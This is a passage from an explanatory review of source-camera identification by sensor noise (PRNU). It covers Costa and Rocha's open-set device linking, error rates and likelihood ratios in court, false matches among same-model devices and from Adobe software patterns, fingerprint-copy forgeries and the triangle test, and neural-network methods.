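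The SVM reached 83.85 per cent accuracy, and carving raised this to 86.19 per cent. Carving had thousands of pairs on each side here, which may be why it helped more than in verification. The error rate of about 14 per cent is still far higher than in verification, as expected without a fingerprint.

The result depends on a step that Costa mentions only briefly. Before training, each of the 27 correlations F is rescaled to

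F′ = (F − min) / (max − min)

Without this rescaling, accuracy never rose above 52 per cent. As Costa describes it, the rescaling uses the minimum and maximum of each pair's own 27 values, so a pair's strongest correlation then always becomes 1 and its weakest 0. Correlations of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would therefore give the same result as 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003.

This is strange, because two pictures from the same camera should differ from other pairs mainly in having higher correlations. If the description is exact, the classifier had no information about the overall level of correlation and had to rely on which squares and channels correlated more strongly than others. It might have learned a pattern across the colours that is typical of real matches and absent from chance correlations. It might also have learned something about how the cameras process their pictures. The classifier may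 have failed without rescaling simply because the raw correlations are tiny, and a radial kernel treats all pairs as nearly identical unless γ is very large.

It is also unclear how well the result would apply to unknown cameras. Costa kept the pairs in each set from repeating but does not describe holding any cameras out of training for this test. The 20,000 pairs were drawn from 8,500 pictures, so the same pictures must also have appeared repeatedly in different pairs. *Unveiling image source* (2025), which compares pictures with a neural network, reports that its method works on cameras both seen and unseen in training.

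### The disputed comparison with Goljan and Fridrich

Costa compared the linking method with Goljan and Fridrich's 2007 method. On Costa's pairs, the 2007 method was right 50.21 per cent of the time with the threshold Goljan and Fridrich suggested, and 51.02 per cent with a threshold recalculated from the training pairs. Both figures are about what guessing would give, although Goljan and Fridrich had detected two thirds of the matching pairs even after fairly strong compression.

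Costa admits that the reimplementation may be wrong, because the 2007 paper gives very few details. Several members of the laboratory programmed the method and got the same result. That makes a simple programming error less likely, but they could all have filled the gaps in the description the same way. Costa also suggests that the method performed worse because it did not pad the smaller picture with zeros when two pictures had different sizes.

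The choice of region probably did more damage. Costa gave the 2007 method only the central square of 512 by 512 pixels, while Costa's own method used nine squares and three colour channels. When two noise patterns are unrelated and their pixels vary independently, their correlation is still typically about 1/√N away from zero, where N is the number of pixels. This is 1/512, or about 0.002, for the central square and about 0.0003 for a whole picture of 4000 by 3000 pixels. A faint true match that would stand out in the whole picture can therefore be lost among chance correlations in the square.

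The 86.19 per cent result therefore shows that the new method can link pictures from these cameras much better than chance, but the 35-point gap does not measure its advantage over Goljan and Fridrich's method. A fairer test would give their method all the pixels the two pictures share, or at least the same nine squares, and include the cleaning steps that Binghamton University recommends.

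## What can go wrong with real evidence

The 2012 paper's method had a balanced accuracy of 98.10 per cent with 15 of 25 cameras known, but it still produced many false matches. For each known camera, the test had 30 pictures from that camera and 720 from the other 24. On average, the method attributed about 29.4 of the 30 and 12.2 of the 720 to the known camera. So 29 per cent of the 41.6 pictures it attributed to a typical camera came from a different one.

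### How likely a match is to be true

The share of matches that are false depends on how many of the searched pictures the camera took. Suppose investigators search 10,000 pictures from the web, and the seized camera took only one of them. At the 2012 rates, the method would probably find that picture, but it would also accept about 169 of the others, so fewer than 1 per cent of its matches would be true.

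Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds after a match = odds before × (share of true matches accepted / share of non-matches accepted)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 0.98/0.0169, or about 58. If other evidence already puts the probability that the camera took the picture at 50 per cent, a match raises it to 98 per cent. If the odds start at 1 to 9,999, a match raises them only to about 1 to 173. Even those odds are probably too high, because nearly all web pictures come from unknown cameras, and the thesis results imply that the carved SVM accepts such pictures about three times as often as pictures from other known cameras.

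The same reasoning shows when a threshold that weighs both errors equally makes sense. To keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible, an examiner should accept a picture only if

likelihood ratio of its score > odds against the camera × (cost of a false match / cost of a missed match)

Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy in effect sets the right-hand side to 1. That is reasonable for sorting several hundred pictures from a suspect's own computer, where the camera may have taken half of them and a false match only means that someone has to check a picture again. But if the camera took one picture in 100 and a false match is ten times as bad as a missed one, the right-hand side is 990, so a threshold chosen for sorting is far too lenient for an accusation.

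### Error rates in court

In US federal courts, the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, requires the judge to check that expert evidence is reliable. The judge can consider whether researchers have tested the method and what its error rate is. An error rate for Costa and Rocha's method measured on 25 or 35 cameras is useful, but a court would need the rate for the cameras that could have taken the picture.

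PRNU has been used as evidence in American courts. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, cite *United States v. Railey*, a 2011 case in the federal court for southern Alabama, as an example. The usual support for such evidence is a 2009 test on more than a million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Significance of image brightness levels for PRNU camera identification* credits that test with standardising the method and notes its use in testimony.

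Li and Law (2025), in *Recent Advances in Deep Learning-Based Source Camera Identification and Device Linking*, give the court-accepted method's error rates as 2.38 per cent for missed matches and 0.0024 per cent for false ones. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 41,000, so about 80 per cent of matches in the search through 10,000 pictures would be true. That share is high because the method uses a strict threshold, and it holds only if the error rates, which date from 2009, still apply.

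Some researchers would rather give the court a likelihood ratio than a verdict of match or no match. Ferrara, Haraksim and Beslay (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Source Camera Attribution by Using Likelihood Ratio Methods*, convert PRNU similarity scores into such ratios, which a court can combine with other evidence. The conversion requires one set of scores from true matches and another from non-matches.

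A likelihood ratio depends on which non-matching pairs the examiner uses. *Source‐anchored, trace‐anchored, and general match score‐based likelihood ratios for camera device identification* presents three versions of the ratio. An examiner can compare the suspect's camera with pictures from other cameras, compare the questioned picture with other cameras' fingerprints, or use pairs that involve neither. All three versions need a sample of other cameras, so likelihood ratios do not remove the open-set problem, but they do require the examiner to state which cameras the sample includes.

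### Different cameras with matching noise

Current PRNU examinations usually replace the simple correlation with the peak-to-correlation energy (PCE). The examiner slides the questioned picture's noise across the fingerprint and calculates the correlation ρ at every shift:

PCE = (highest ρ)² / (average of ρ² at shifts away from the peak)

The usual threshold is 60, so the peak has to be about 7.7 times the typical size of the other correlations. If those correlations followed a normal distribution, chance would produce such a value at one fixed alignment about once in 100 trillion comparisons. In the 2009 test, about one comparison in 42,000 gave a false match. Most of those false matches must therefore have had another cause, such as a pattern that several cameras shared or a mislabelled picture.

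Iuliani and colleagues tested whether the threshold still works on newer devices. They collected over 33,000 Flickr pictures from 372 phones and 114 cameras, covering 70 models. For each device they built a fingerprint from 20 to 35 pictures, then compared it with up to 200 pictures that other people had taken with the same model. For 12 of the 13 iPhone models the false-match rate was at most 0.8 per cent, but other devices did much worse:

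| Device and picture size | False matches with other devices of the same model |
|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro, 12 megapixels | 8.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10, 12 megapixels | 18.1% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 20 megapixels | 27.4% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 40 megapixels | 0% |
| Huawei P20 Pro, 10 megapixels | 28.6% |
| Nikon D780, 13 megapixels | 38.5% |
| Nokia PureView 808, 38 megapixels | 48.4% |
| Fujifilm X-T30, 26 megapixels | 99.2% |

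A match with a particular X-T30 is almost useless for deciding which X-T30 took a picture. Serial numbers in the metadata confirmed that the X-T30 pictures came from different cameras. One figure in the paper is uncertain because the text puts the Sigma fp above 60 per cent, while the results table gives it zero and the Sony DSC-RX0 66.4 per cent.

A higher threshold would not solve the problem, because false matches often scored well above the median true match. Iuliani and colleagues conclude that the Neyman–Pearson approach might not yield a reliable threshold even with tests on many devices of the same model. Carving would have the same problem, because it also can only move a cut-off along a single score. Costa and Rocha's extra measurements might help if the shared pattern affected only some squares or colours, but they never tested their method on such devices.

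No single cause explains all the false matches. Most of the iPhone 11 Pro's involved portrait mode, which blurs the background artificially. The Huawei Mate 20 Pro failed only at reduced resolutions, possibly because of how it combines neighbouring pixels, but the P30 Lite also combines pixels and had almost no false matches. Neither the metadata nor the content of the pictures explained the Samsung Galaxy S10e's false matches.

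### Edited and badly exposed pictures

Butora and Bas (2024), in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, traced one of these problems to software. They examined seven sources of pictures from the Leica Q2, a camera with a 38 per cent false-match rate in the earlier study. Five produced false matches, and all five had metadata showing that the pictures had passed through Adobe Lightroom or Photoshop. Iuliani and colleagues had tried to exclude edited pictures by checking a metadata field against a list of more than 90 programs, but their check missed these.

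Adobe's programs add a faint pattern of 128 by 128 pixels, repeated across the whole picture, when they convert it from 16 to 8 bits per colour. Adobe told Butora and Bas that the pattern prevents visible bands in smooth areas. The researchers found it in a picture from 2014. Two unrelated people can therefore have the same pattern in their photographs if they use the same program. Costa's tests could not reveal this, because nobody had edited the pictures in the collection. Using smaller squares would not prevent the problem, since each 512-by-512-pixel square has room for 16 copies of the pattern.

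Subtracting one standard copy does not work, because the pattern varies with the brightness of the picture, the computer's processor and the JPEG settings. Butora and Bas instead estimate it separately for each source by averaging all the 128-by-128 tiles of the noise. They then remove from each tile W the part that resembles the average w:

W′ = W − max(0, W · w / ‖w‖²) w

Cleaning only the pictures used for the fingerprint eliminated the false matches in the Leica test. The false matches between Nikon D780s and between Nikon Z50s remain unexplained, because those pictures showed no repeating pattern.

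Editing can also hide a true match. Li and Law took 15 pictures with a camera's default settings, and these had an average PCE of 63.37. The average fell to 0.15 with the camera's vividness setting turned up and to 0.27 with a beautifying app. No enhanced picture scored above 2.06. The drop is too large to dismiss, although the test was small and the unedited pictures averaged barely more than the usual threshold of 60.

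Poor exposure also changes the error rates. Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026) cite a 2024 study by Flenner and Farid in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*. Dark pictures produced about one false match in 200, roughly 200 times the 2009 rate, and very bright pictures led to more missed matches. Geradts and colleagues conclude that PRNU can no longer count as a universal "gold standard", particularly for smartphones.

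### Few reference pictures

Police sometimes have only a handful of pictures from a camera. The PRNU-Bench test by Croitoru and colleagues imitates this by building each fingerprint from five pictures instead of the usual 50 or more. The task was to identify which of 76 cameras, none of them used in training, had taken each test picture.

The classic method identified the right camera for 29.13 per cent of the pictures. Croitoru and colleagues' own method did best in the comparison, at 73.65 per cent. It multiplies the fingerprint by the questioned picture's noise, pixel by pixel, and passes the result to a neural network. Ordinary correlation adds up these products with equal weight, whereas the network can learn which parts of the picture to weight more heavily.

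The network could also decide whether a picture and a fingerprint matched. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches were equally common, each error rate was 9.73 per cent, compared with 20.69 per cent for the classic method. A match reported by the network at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of only about 9, which is useful for choosing which cameras to examine first but weak as evidence against a suspect.

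These results are probably worse than an examiner would get with full-size pictures. Croitoru and colleagues shrank the pictures to at most 1400 by 1400 pixels, which damages the noise. A version of the correlation method with a modern denoising network was right 58.97 per cent of the time at that size and 13.31 per cent at 768 by 768. The true camera was always among the 76, so the naming test did not measure how well a method rejects pictures from a camera outside the set.

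### Copied fingerprints

All these errors can happen by accident, but someone can also forge a match. In 2011, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen showed that a forger can copy a camera's fingerprint from its owner's published photographs into a picture that another camera took. The 2012 work by Costa and Rocha did not address such attacks.

Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, simulated 100 forgeries. Copying the fingerprint raised the pictures' average PCE against the target camera from about 0 to 60.0, and the changes were invisible to the eye. Geradts adjusted each forgery until it reached the threshold, so by design an examiner who relied on PCE alone would have attributed every one to the wrong camera.

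The triangle test, a defence against forged fingerprints, looks for a link between the questioned picture and the photographs from which the forger took the camera's fingerprint. Geradts compared each picture's result with the results for 20 pictures from unrelated cameras. The test detected all the forgeries when the cut-off was set to flag 5 per cent of innocent pictures, and 99 per cent of them when it was set to flag 1 per cent. A conventional fixed cut-off of three standard deviations also caught every forgery, but it flagged 13 per cent of the innocent pictures.

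Geradts warns that these thresholds are not suitable for casework, because the experiment used simulated sensors of only 128 by 128 pixels. A bigger problem is that the innocent pictures came from a camera unrelated to the target. In a real case, the examiner has to distinguish a forgery from a picture that the target camera took. A genuine picture also shares noise with the owner's published photographs, so it should score higher on the triangle test than an unrelated one. The experiment does not show how often the test would flag a genuine picture as forged.

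Forgers can now also use neural networks. According to Geradts, these weaken the link that the triangle test depends on, and nobody yet has an equally explainable test for them.

### Camera models in an open set

Rocha returned to unknown cameras in the 2019 study with Mendes Júnior and colleagues, which dealt with camera models rather than individual devices. The researchers combined five sets of measurements, 12 classifiers and three training procedures in 180 ways.

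Two sets of measurements came from hand-designed formulas, and three came from layers of a neural network. The classifiers included decision boundary carving. Each picture supplied 32 patches of 64 by 64 pixels, and a majority vote among the patches decided the answer.

The known cameras were 18 models from the Dresden Image Database, a standard collection in the field. The unknown ones came from Costa's collection of 35 cameras and from about 11,000 Flickr pictures covering more than 250 models. This was a much broader sample of unknown cameras than Costa had used.

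The three training procedures differed in how they chose a classifier's settings. The first used only pictures from known camera models. The second treated half of the known models as unknown when choosing the settings, then trained the final classifier on all 18. The third added pictures from models that the neural network had not been trained on. The second and third performed about equally well across all measures, so examiners may not need extra cameras to prepare for unknown ones.

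The best single combination used network measurements and an SVM that estimates how likely a picture is to have come from each known model. It correctly named the model for 86 per cent of pictures from known models and rejected almost 80 per cent of those from unknown models, an average of about 83 per cent. It assigned the remaining unknown pictures, about one in five, to known models. The original network could not reject pictures, so it assigned all the unknown ones to known models. Letting several classifiers vote raised the average by about 2.5 points. Classifiers using the hand-designed measurements rejected more than 90 per cent of unknown pictures but correctly named the model for fewer than half of the known ones.

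Mendes Júnior and colleagues also trained classifiers only to separate known models from unknown ones, using the leftover Dresden models as examples of the unknown. These classifiers accepted almost every picture from the other two collections as known. Any method that learns about unknown cameras from a few available ones, including carving, could fail in the same way.

### Networks for individual devices

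Later studies used neural networks to identify individual devices. *Open-Set Source Camera Device Identification of Digital Images Using Deep Learning*, a 2022 paper by Manisha, Chang-Tsun Li and Kotegar, combined a neural network with an open-set classifier. It reports better results than earlier methods on devices outside the training set, even after social networks had processed the pictures.

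The evidence for networks in general is less encouraging. Li and Law reviewed 30 studies and found that networks identified camera models with an average accuracy of 92 per cent. For individual devices, accuracy averaged about 82 per cent when the tests had fewer than two devices per model, and 44 per cent when they had more. The networks evidently learned mostly what cameras of the same model have in common. The PRNU methods in the review identified individual devices with at least 90 per cent accuracy when each fingerprint was made from 50 smooth pictures.

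The most notable recent progress has been in device linking. *Unveiling image source*, by Zheng, Siu and Law, uses a Siamese network, a pair of identical networks that each process a patch from one of the two pictures. They are trained to produce similar outputs if the patches come from the same device and different outputs otherwise. A further step uses the surrounding parts of the patch to suppress traces of the scene, and the final score is an average over several pairs of patches.

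Li and Law report in their review, which shares an author with the paper, that the Siamese network had an F1 score of 0.82 in a test with 30 devices from nine models. F1 combines the share of true matches found with the share of reported matches that are true, and a perfect score is 1. An earlier network scored 0.22, about the same as PRNU methods, and another scored 0.12.

Half of the pairs in Costa's linking test were true matches, so its accuracy of 86.19 per cent is less similar than it may look. If only one pair in 30 were a true match, and matching and non-matching pairs were misjudged at the same rate, that accuracy would correspond to an F1 score of about 0.29. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different cameras.

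Li and Law do not consider the Siamese network ready for forensic use because it still produces too many false matches. It is also less accurate on enhanced pictures. In their test, its accuracy was 88.9 per cent with the camera's default settings, 60.5 per cent with the vividness setting turned up and 58.0 per cent on pictures edited with a beautifying app.
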